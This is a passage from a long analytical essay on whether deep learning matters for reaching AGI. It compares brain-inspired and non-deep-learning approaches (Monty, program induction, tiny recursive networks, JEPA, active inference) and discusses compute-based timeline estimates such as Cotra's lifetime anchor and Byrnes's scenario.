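BabyLM suggests that part of this difference is avoidable. In the 2023 competition, a model trained on 100 million words outscored some models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic understanding. But the best entries went through the same text many times, which no child does, and the 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes. The small models also lack the broad knowledge and reasoning of a thirteen-year-old.

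Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used even less data in 2024. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words spoken nearby. The network matched a word to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It started with no special knowledge of language, so ordinary deep learning can learn the meanings of some common nouns from a small part of one child's experience, but verbs, grammar and conversation are much harder.

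The comparison is unfair to the networks in some ways. A child also sees, touches and acts, and adults answer when the child speaks. Sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn to talk too. Evolution has prepared the brain for learning as well. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the genome can't contain a ready-made language model. But it could specify a better learning algorithm or a more suitable starting arrangement of neurons.

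The difference in data efficiency supports the sceptic more than any other comparison with the brain. A system that needs thousands of times as much text as a child is probably missing something about how people learn, and will perform poorly in fields with little data. This is evidence that current deep learning is insufficient for general intelligence. It doesn't show that the missing part would replace gradient descent, since better starting weights or better-chosen training data could also close the gap.

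### An AGI need not resemble a brain

A difference between networks and brains counts against deep learning only to the extent that an AGI would work like a brain. The brain had to be made of living cells, run on about 20 watts, and grow from a single cell. Engineers have none of these limits. For example, the cortex may lack backpropagation because neurons can't send exact errors backwards, which computer chips can do easily.

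Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the first AGI will learn in the same way as the cortex. If experiments proved that the cortex uses nothing like gradient descent, this would support the middle version only in the cases where AGI learns like the cortex. If they proved instead that the cortex approximates gradient descent, this person could give the middle version at most a 50% chance, however poorly they thought of language models. A sceptic who wants to argue confidently from neuroscience that deep learning is irrelevant to AGI therefore has to show both that the brain learns differently and that only the brain's way of learning could produce AGI.

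## Results from neuroscience-based and other AI research

A sceptic who showed both of these things would establish only the middle version. The strong version also rules out neuroscience and every branch of AI outside deep learning, so we have to look at what researchers in those fields have built. Most of the programs below come from people who doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. Some contain no neural network, but others are deep networks in an unusual arrangement.

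### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins builds on the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins adds that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its patch of skin or retina is as it moves over them. Thousands of columns may therefore hold models of the same mug, and a kind of vote among them settles what the person is touching.

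Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty, the first program built on this theory. Monty contains no deep network. Its sensor sees one small patch of an object at a time and reports the patch's position, the orientation of the surface and its colour. To learn an object, Monty stores these reports as points in a three-dimensional coordinate system that belongs to that object. To recognise one, it keeps a long list of hypotheses, each of which specifies an object, a rotation and a place on the object. When the sensor moves by v, Monty updates the place x in each hypothesis:

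x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹ · v

Here R is the hypothesized rotation. Monty then compares the sensor's new reading with the points stored near that place, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's score. Suppose the sensor starts on a curved wall that could belong to a mug or a soup can, then moves onto a handle. The can's model has no handle, so the score of every soup-can hypothesis falls. Monty can also plan such a move. It finds the point on the mug's model that is farthest from the can's model, which is on the handle, and moves the sensor there.

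Monty learned 77 simulated household objects from 14 views each. It correctly identified 98.6% of them in familiar orientations, and 88.1% when Leadholm and colleagues turned them to new angles and added noise to the sensor. When they also made every surface the same blue, it identified 73.1%, because it relies mainly on shape. After one view of each object, it was right about half the time, compared with about 30% for a vision Transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for random guessing. A Transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs matched Monty at identifying objects, but not at estimating their orientation.

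Monty also learned the objects one after another with only slight forgetting, while the Transformer overwrote old objects as it learned new ones. Monty forgets little because it stores each object's points separately, so learning a fork can't damage what it has stored about a spoon. A deep network with frozen weights would have the same advantage if software stored its outputs for each object in a separate file. The computation Monty needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which would be a serious problem for a system that had learned as much as a person. While Monty was learning, a trainer told it which object it was looking at and which way the object was turned.

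Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty resembles the methods robots use to locate themselves on a map. Hawkins's theory needs a much bigger step to reach AGI, since it holds that people use the same kind of coordinate system to think about mathematics and society, but the 2025 tests cover only household objects.

The project's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), calls Monty a simple, first-generation implementation. An announcement on Business Wire describes the project's move to an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees. Numenta, the company Hawkins co-founded to study the cortex, would use its neuroscience to improve deep learning. The project is very small for one that hopes to replace the dominant approach to AI, but it is active. Its quarterly review *2026/04* (2026) lists 197 merged code changes, a prototype that uses a new physics simulator, and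 better modelling of objects made of parts.

### How much of the brain anyone would have to understand

If building a brain-like AGI required a full explanation of the brain, seven people would have no chance, and neither would seven thousand. Byrnes thinks it requires far less, and *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives three reasons:

- A learning algorithm is simpler than what it learns. The code that trains an image classifier fits on a page, though nobody can fully explain the millions of weights it produces.
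- An algorithm is simpler than the physical thing that runs it. A person can understand long division without knowing how a calculator's transistors work.
- An AGI wouldn't need everything in the brain. In 2014 Chinese doctors described a woman born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech slightly, but had married and raised a child.

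Byrnes had defended the second reason at length in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His main example is a group of about 30 neurons in lobsters and crabs that produces a rhythm. Biologists have known its wiring for decades but still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises. (Byrnes took this from *The Idea of the Brain* and says he did not check the book's references.) Yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of Python. Byrnes argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write code that does the same thing. He draws the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence should be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because we know what human intelligence achieves, while any detail of the worm might be an accident or might help it only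 once in five generations.

The opposing view is that the brain's details matter. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed a neural network of five to eight layers to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron responds to its inputs. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software research company Galois, discusses features of the brain that machine learning mostly ignores. It says pessimists may take these features as evidence that AGI is a long way off, but concedes that they may not matter, because engineers inspired by the brain need not copy it exactly.

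Byrnes's reasons weaken the argument from complexity. A neuron's exact response may be complicated for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, as with the lobster's rhythm. But the lobster example works because we already know that the circuit's job is to make a rhythm, and nobody knows the job of most circuits in the cortex. We know that the cortex as a whole predicts and plans, but that description is too general to identify the cortex's algorithm, since it also fits DreamerV3.

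The third reason also depends on which parts an AGI doesn't need. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes says the cortex needs signals from older parts of the brain, for example to mark human speech as worth attending to. He expects these parts to be harder to understand than the cortex. He admits that his forecast of an AGI within a few decades rests on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He also admits that many neuroscientists who know more than he does expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

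Neuroscience has already given AI some usable ideas. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* notes that one of DeepMind's early systems partly imitated dopamine-based learning and the way the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, replays past experience. The essay predicts that AI will gain more from the study of the brain, though it calls present knowledge of the brain primitive and says the Transformer drew little from neuroscience.

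### What wiring maps reveal about learning

Mapping all of a brain's connections seems like a direct way to look for its algorithm. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published such a map for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers recorded activity from about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

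The mouse map shows that neurons that respond to similar things connect more often than neurons that are merely close together. Under Hebb's rule, connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, which would produce this pattern. But the map records the connections at only one moment, so it doesn't show how they change, which is what a learning rule describes.

Sometimes one neuron's output fibre makes two separate connections with the same branch of another neuron. Both connections have experienced nearly the same activity on each side, so if activity determines their strength, they should be about the same size. In rats and mice, the two connections are much closer in size than chance would predict. This supports the idea that activity controls strength, but it doesn't identify the rule. An approximation to backpropagation would also make the two connections alike, because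 it depends on the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error, which both connections share.

The fly is a clearer case. When a fly learns that a smell predicts a shock, dopamine weakens connections from the neurons that represent the smell. Biologists learned this rule by experimenting on living flies, not from the map, which later showed which dopamine neurons reach which connections. Recording the same animal before and after it learns is slower than mapping, but it provides the information that a map lacks.

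In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They then used deep learning to find the unknown properties of its neurons and connections, training the network by gradient descent to detect motion. The simulated neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, so the wiring and the task were enough to predict a lot about what the neurons do. The study couldn't show how a fly acquires these properties, since the researchers found them by backpropagation, and evolution probably fixed most of them in the fly before it hatched.

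### Learning by writing programs

Another group of researchers starts from psychology. People can see one example of a new letter and then recognise or draw it, and Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2015 that they do so by inferring a small program for producing it. Their system, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as the result of three steps:

P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) · P(drawing | program) · P(image | drawing)

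The program specifies how many pen strokes there are, which simple movements make up each stroke and where one stroke joins another. Each drawing is one run of that program, with small variations in the strokes, and the image is the resulting ink. The system used recordings of people writing in 30 alphabets to learn how probable different programs and drawings are. Given one image of a new character, it searches for the few programs that best explain it. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it calculates how likely those programs would be to produce that image.

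In the main test, a person or program saw one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find it among 20 characters from that alphabet drawn by someone else.

| Who or what took the test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Deep network trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

The system could also draw new versions of a character, and most judges could not reliably tell its drawings from people's. It didn't use deep learning, but Lake and colleagues had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, so it couldn't have learned to recognise faces in the same way. When they reviewed the field in 2019, they found that neural networks had improved a lot at recognising characters, often on easier versions of the test, but had made less progress on the other tasks, such as drawing. In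 2023 Lake, one of the leading advocates of program induction, got a humanlike result from a deep network. He and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary Transformer on a long series of small invented languages, and it learned to combine the words of a new one about as well as people do, with similar mistakes.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need its developers to supply the right building blocks for each subject. It repeats three steps:

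1. It searches for short programs that solve the problems it has been given, with a neural network suggesting which instructions to try first.
2. It looks for pieces that several solutions share and adds them to its library as new instructions.
3. It trains the network on its solutions and on problems it makes up by running random programs.

As its library grows, DreamCoder can write hard programs with fewer instructions. It learned to sort a list by first inventing an instruction for finding the largest number, then one for finding the nth largest. It found the sorting program within ten minutes, but its developers estimated that a blind search using only the original instructions would have taken more than 10^72 years. It also found 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and formulas after inventing some vector algebra.

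DreamCoder's weakness was its search, because its network had no information beyond the problems it was given. Language models have now largely replaced that network. In 2025 Eric Pang had the language model Grok 4 write Python programs for ARC tasks and keep the useful ones in a library, a method he based on DreamCoder. The method scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the best result at the time, though language models without such a library have since passed 90%. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than people had managed with a method from 1969.

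Researchers therefore still actively use program induction, but mostly in combination with deep learning. It can also produce an explicit rule that a person can read and a computer can run exactly, which a network's weights don't provide. Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine program induction with deep learning.

### Very small recursive networks

In 2025 two tiny networks did surprisingly well on ARC tasks. Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June, with 27 million parameters. They reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed the score to the model's design, loosely based on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's laboratory in Montreal replaced both modules with a single two-layer network with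 7 million parameters. Her Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time.

It works by revising a draft. Given a question x, it keeps a current answer y and a set of working notes z, both of them lists of numbers, and applies the same network f again and again:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z), once

It goes through this cycle three times in each round of revision, and runs up to 16 rounds. The two layers therefore carry out up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 successive layer computations, compared with 96 in one pass of GPT-3. This greater depth suits puzzles that need many dependent steps.

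When the ARC Prize Foundation tested the earlier model on hidden tasks, it scored 32% instead of 40.3%. The foundation also found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size lowered the score only slightly, so the brain-inspired design explained little of the result. Having the model repeatedly revise its answers helped much more. Much of the score also came from training on the test tasks' worked examples, which the rules allow. Trained on those examples alone, the model still got about three quarters of its usual score.

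Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model later that year. The network receives a label for each task, and when they replaced the label with a blank or random one, its accuracy fell to zero. Gradient descent had found each task's rule during training and stored it under the task's label. The network had not learned to infer a rule from a few examples, which people and language models can do. Most of the accuracy came from the first step of recursion, and voting over 1,000 altered versions of each task added about 11 points.

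These analyses make the networks less impressive as models of reasoning, but more interesting as evidence about gradient descent. In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further by training a 76,000-parameter network only on the puzzle it had to solve. This approach solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. If gradient descent can sometimes find a rule from three examples, language models may need so much data more because they learn such a broad range of things, or because of how people train them, than because of gradient descent itself. None of these methods has yet worked outside puzzles.

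### LeCun's world models

LeCun wants a machine to predict what will happen next in the world, as he thinks animals do, but not every detail of it. A program that tries to predict each pixel of a video wastes effort on things like the movement of leaves. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead converts a scene x and a later scene y into summaries, and predicts one summary from the other. It reduces

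error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

where E is a deep network that makes the summaries, P is another that predicts, and a is the action taken in between, if there is one. There is an easy way to cheat. If E gives every scene the same summary, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. Developers prevent this by, for example, making the target summary with a slowly changing copy of E, or by penalising summaries that vary too little.

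To act, the system takes a picture of the goal, predicts a summary of the result of each of several action sequences, and chooses the sequence whose summary is closest to the goal's. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun worked there, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, where it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action and was sensitive to the position of the camera.

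This is a good result for so little robot data, but it is far from the planning an AGI would do, and the longer tasks required people to supply pictures of intermediate goals. In the same month, Meta released IntPhys 2, a test of spotting physically impossible events in videos, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People got nearly all of it right, while most of the models tested did little better than guessing.

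LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about $1 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial uses might take years. The same month, LeCun and researchers from several universities presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It handled simple simulated control tasks about as well as systems built on much larger networks, and planned up to 48 times faster. Most of the public evidence so far comes from Meta and university groups, and the funding reflects investors' expectations more than the company's results.

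### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that perception, learning and action all serve to keep one quantity low. An agent has a model p of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o, and a set of beliefs q about those states. Its free energy is

F = average over q of [log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

F is low when the beliefs explain the observations well without being needlessly specific. The agent can lower F by changing its beliefs. To choose an action, it estimates the free energy each plan would lead to, which is lower for plans that reach preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. The agent therefore doesn't need the separate reward for curiosity that many reinforcement-learning programs need.

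The mathematics doesn't specify one algorithm, and some researchers implement it with deep networks. In 2025 VERSES, a company where Friston is chief scientist, presented AXIOM, which doesn't use them. AXIOM divides the screen into objects, sorts them into types, and learns simple rules for how each type moves and what happens when two objects meet. It adds a rule when the existing ones don't explain an observation, and merges similar rules. VERSES tested it on ten small games with 10,000 moves of practice in each, roughly as many as a person would need. AXIOM generally scored at least as well as DreamerV3 and another deep network, with at most about 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

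VERSES also designed the games, which consist of a few coloured shapes moving in simple ways. AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of such objects, so the games suit it unusually well. DreamerV3 normally gets much more practice than it got here. The result shows that correct built-in knowledge of objects can replace a lot of data. Testing AXIOM on games that other people chose would be more informative.

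### Which lines are live in 2026

| Line of work | Deep learning it contains | Money and people | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | None | A nonprofit with a handful of staff | Code is public, but its own team ran the main tests |
| Program induction | None in Lake's system, a guiding network in DreamCoder, language models in most current work | Universities, Ndea and the large laboratories | Many groups use the methods, and ARC Prize has verified several scores |
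| Small recursive networks | Everything that learns | Small teams at Samsung, Sapient and universities | ARC Prize retested both models and got lower scores |
| JEPA | Everything that learns | Meta and about $1 billion for AMI Labs | Outside researchers can run Meta's models and have built their own |
| AXIOM | None | One small listed company | Code is public, but the company made the test games |

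Program induction and world models look like the most active approaches, since each has useful results, several independent groups and plenty of funding. Outside researchers have examined the recursive networks most thoroughly, and their findings have weakened the case that these networks reason in a new way. Monty and AXIOM are the best tests of whether anything works without deep learning, but researchers have only begun to try them on tasks that their developers didn't choose. This doesn't make them unlikely to contain something an AGI needs. Neural networks also had little funding for decades, though so did many ideas that never worked.

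The meaning of the middle version depends on which of these approaches count as deep learning. If the term covers every network with many layers that learns by gradient descent, it includes JEPA and the recursive models, so accepting the middle version means rejecting several of the main alternatives to language models as well as language models. If it covers only large Transformers that predict text, it excludes LeCun's and Jolicoeur-Martineau's models, but the middle version is then reduced to roughly half of the weak version.

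Program induction is a harder case because a language model might write the code for an AGI that contains no neural network. The middle version would then be true in the sense that the AGI shares no algorithm with deep learning, but false in practice, because a deep learning system wrote the AGI's code.

The strong version has a different problem. In the shared-algorithm sense, it implies that an AGI would not use any procedure researchers have already found for searching for programs and reusing their parts, planning with a learned model, tracking where things are as it moves, or seeking information when it is uncertain. As with AlphaGo, some of these descriptions are general enough to fit any intelligent agent. But DreamCoder's way of building a library and Monty's way of updating a position are specific enough to write down and run. An AGI might still use none of these procedures, but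 nobody knows enough about how an AGI would work to be confident of that.

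## What would carry over to a different algorithm

Even if AGI uses an algorithm that has nothing in common with deep networks, deep learning could still help researchers develop it. They would need computers, training data, tests and people who can build large systems, and deep learning has attracted money for all of these. Current deep learning systems might also help them find the algorithm.

### What earlier changes of method kept

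For about thirty years, most AI researchers wrote symbolic programs, which apply rules that people write. An expert system of the 1980s could hold thousands of if-then rules that engineers had collected by interviewing doctors or geologists. Hardly any of those rules ended up in neural networks. Statistical programs replaced many of the symbolic ones in the 1990s, and deep networks later replaced the statistical ones, but engineers reused some earlier work each time.

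| Task, and when deep networks took over | What engineers kept | What they dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 2016 | Looking ahead through a tree of moves | Hand-written rules for judging positions |
| Recognising images, 2012 | Labelled photographs and a yearly contest | Hand-designed detectors for edges and corners |
| Translation, about 2016 | Millions of paired sentences and an automatic way of scoring | Tables of matching phrases |
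| Predicting text, 2010s | Collections of text, and the next word as the thing to predict | Counts of short word sequences |

Researchers can test a new algorithm on data that was made for a different purpose. Linguists marked the grammatical structure of the sentences in the Penn Tree Bank so that programs could learn to parse. Brown and colleagues ignored the grammatical markings and used only the sentences to measure GPT-3's perplexity, a measure that IBM's speech-recognition researchers had introduced in 1977.

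Data and ways of measuring performance survived best. Hand-written knowledge of how to solve the problem was mostly dropped, but tree search survived, and AlphaProof still depends on Lean, which comes from the symbolic tradition. In all four cases, however, the new method did the same job as the old one. A trillion words of text might be less useful to an AGI that learned mainly by acting than the Penn Tree Bank was to GPT-3.

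Hardware has a mixed record of carrying over. In the early 1980s several companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the language of most symbolic AI. The market for these machines collapsed from 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp more cheaply, and neural-network researchers had no use for them. Graphics processors did better because the video games they were designed for happen to need the same kind of arithmetic as neural networks.

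Today's AI chips multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, but they are much slower at programs that branch often or jump around in memory. Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that a method can win because it suits the available chips, not because it is the better idea. Program induction, which searches through many different small programs, might get only a small fraction of such a chip's advertised speed. Anyone who says that today's computers will carry over is therefore assuming that the new algorithm will suit them.

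### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks themselves came back after most of the field had given up on them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, had one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. The simplest example is a unit that should turn on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If it turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, it has to meet four conditions:

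- Both inputs 0, unit off: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first input 1, unit on: w₁ > t
- Only the second input 1, unit on: w₂ > t
- Both inputs 1, unit off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work.

A second layer removes the problem. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but they guessed that studying them would lead nowhere, and nobody had a good way to train the inner layers. Funding for neural network research became scarce in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much their book contributed.

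The missing method was backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa published its central calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos proposed using it for networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Interest in neural networks fell again in the 1990s, when simpler statistical methods did as well on the small datasets of the time.

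In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses at the main object in a photograph. It was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet used backpropagation and convolution, both from the 1980s. Its makers added some improvements, but they also had over a million labelled photographs and two graphics cards, which nobody had in 1986.

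Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, and the mistake was to judge a whole family of machines by its simplest member. People who dismiss all deep learning because of GPT-3's faults, or program induction because DreamCoder was slow, risk the same mistake. But this history is easy to remember because neural networks later succeeded, and most abandoned methods were never revived.

The 26-year delay from 1986 to 2012 is more useful here. Much of it came from a lack of data and computing power. Those shortages would probably not delay an AGI algorithm published tomorrow.

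### Birds, airships and engines

A new design can take parts from old ones, as suggested by Byrnes's example of the Wright brothers, who borrowed from both birds and airships. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers built wings that a pilot could twist. They took the idea of a propeller from ships and airships but found no usable theory of how propellers worked, so they designed the blades as small wings moving in a circle.

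By 1903 car makers had improved the petrol engine so much that the Wright brothers' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, could build a light one of about 12 horsepower in six weeks. Someone who rightly rejected both birds and airships as models could still have forecast aeroplanes fairly well by watching engines get lighter. Improvements in computer chips might play the same part for AGI.

The comparison has at least two weaknesses. First, the Wrights could calculate how much power an aeroplane would need, using the lift and drag they measured on about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel in 1901. Nobody has an equation for how much computation a general intelligence needs. Second, the comparison assumes that language models resemble airships, which did fly, rather than the monkey in Dreyfus's joke, which climbed to the top of a tree and was no closer to reaching the moon. We would already need to know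 a good deal about AGI to tell which they resemble.

The comparison with airships underrates deep learning in one respect, because language models can be used to write the code for experiments on a rival algorithm, whereas airships were not used to design aeroplanes.

### A human lifetime of computation

The nearest thing to a calculation of the engine power is an estimate based on the brain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, included it in a 2020 draft report on when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She called it the lifetime anchor:

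10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

A computer running at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the middle of Joe Carlsmith's estimates of what it takes to match a brain, would perform 10^24 operations in about 30 years (10^9 seconds). Cotra put the cost of that many operations at around $10 million at 2019 prices.

Byrnes took up the figure a year later in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, and that people don't yet understand this algorithm but can, and will eventually find it. He wrote that he did not exactly believe these assumptions, and described them as something like Jeff Hawkins's view. He wanted to know what would happen after the discovery if they were true.

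Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She had two main objections to it:

- It doesn't fit what researchers know about training deep networks. To train one to this level with 10^24 operations, its makers would need a model 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper to run than the brain, and a task that gave feedback within seconds.
- Somebody should have done it already. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 operations in 2019, and many companies could have paid for ten or a hundred times as much.

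Byrnes answered that rules for training deep networks need not apply to another kind of algorithm, and that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has found. Both answers follow from his assumptions, which Cotra had rejected, so he and Cotra disagree more about how likely his scenario is than about what would happen in it.

Cotra and Byrnes disagree about efficiency. Cotra multiplied the 10^24 by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human products tend to need far more energy to make or run than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thought this counted the same disadvantage twice. By his figures, a computer doing 10^15 operations per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage in energy. Another factor of 1,000 would bring the power to 200 megawatts.

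He expected the true factor to be well below 1 after a few years of improvement, because running an algorithm directly takes less work than simulating the neurons that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. This is a good reason not to add a penalty for hardware. It is a weaker reason to expect a factor below 1, because engineers might instead find a less efficient variant of the brain's algorithm, which could easily need 1,000 times as much computation.

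Developers have since used far more computation than the lifetime figure:

| Training run or estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | about 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Human lifetime | 10^24 |
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (2025), as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Human lifetime with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10^27 |

The computation used for Grok 4 was enough for 500 human lifetimes, and even Cotra's adjusted figure is only twice that amount. If a lifetime of computation were enough with known methods, AGI should probably have arrived by now, so Cotra's doubts look sound. The same facts don't count against Byrnes, because his scenario requires an algorithm that nobody has had. In his scenario, computing power has not been the obstacle for years, so the missing algorithm is the only explanation left for why AGI hasn't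 arrived.

Past predictions based on hardware are a reason for caution. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain at 10 trillion operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach it before 2010. Supercomputers did reach that speed, but none was generally intelligent.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejected all predictions of AGI based on the brain's computation. In the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the effects of better software and better hardware on computer chess. A competitor with a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computers, while the winner's own program could have won on modern hardware for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent. But software matters much more for reaching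 the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs hardly benefit from extra computation at that level.

Old algorithms can leave most of today's computing power unused, so a better one might produce large gains at once. Nobody can use Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 training operations to predict how good an unknown algorithm would be.

### From discovery to a working system

Byrnes also estimated how long engineers would need to turn the algorithm from "janky grad-student code" into an industrial system. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, with the leading software for building deep networks and Google's first chips for them arriving in 2015 and 2016. Byrnes expected the next algorithm to take less time, perhaps three to six years, because the money, the trained programmers, the data centres and the habit of spending millions on one training run would already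 be there.

He allowed up to five more years for training. AlphaStar's training took 14 days for 10^23 operations, so at the same speed a lifetime's computation would take 140 days, if the new algorithm could also be split across hundreds of chips. He thought one or two full-length runs might be enough after many small trials, and that videos and books could replace most experience with a real robot. He therefore considered it "plausible", meaning more than about 25% likely, that transformative AI would arrive less than ten years after the discovery.

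The seven-year figure depends heavily on the choice of dates. Counting from 1986, when researchers widely adopted backpropagation, the same development took 33 years. Byrnes can reply that researchers spent most of those years waiting for powerful enough computers. But GPT-2 was not AGI, so the seven years measure only how long it took to bring deep learning to industrial scale. They are a guide to AGI only if the new algorithm needs nothing beyond that scaling.

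The estimate bears on b, the chance of AGI within 20 years if deep learning is irrelevant. Let d be the chance that someone finds the algorithm in the next ten years, and s the chance that engineers then need less than ten years to build an AGI with it. Then b is at least d × s. (It is somewhat higher, since a later discovery could also lead to AGI in time.)

| Chance of discovery in ten years (d) | d × s if s = 0.25 | d × s if s = 0.75 |
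|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Chips, software and trained engineers mostly raise s. That brings AGI much closer in the bottom row but hardly matters in the top row, where no amount of engineering helps until somebody has the idea. A sceptic can therefore accept that nearly everything built for deep learning would be useful to an AGI project and still think AGI is unlikely to come soon. To show that deep learning makes the discovery itself more likely, its defenders have to point to something other than infrastructure.

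### Can AI systems find new kinds of algorithm?

An obvious candidate is AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the versions that an automatic evaluator scores highest. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The system also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, and it reduced weeks of expert work on such calculations to days. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

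People still have to set the task. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's user provides a starting program and usually the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid answers.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined where the improvements come from. They couldn't study AlphaEvolve, so they recorded 121 runs of four similar, publicly available programs on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common change was adjusting a number in the code. Structural changes had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score, but the language models made them less often. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier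 in the same lineage.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and let a standard optimiser adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 attempts each. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the full run's best program. The later part of these runs was therefore mostly an inefficient way of tuning numbers, though the earlier part had found program structures worth tuning. The researchers also used several mid-sized models, which may generate fewer ideas than the best models.

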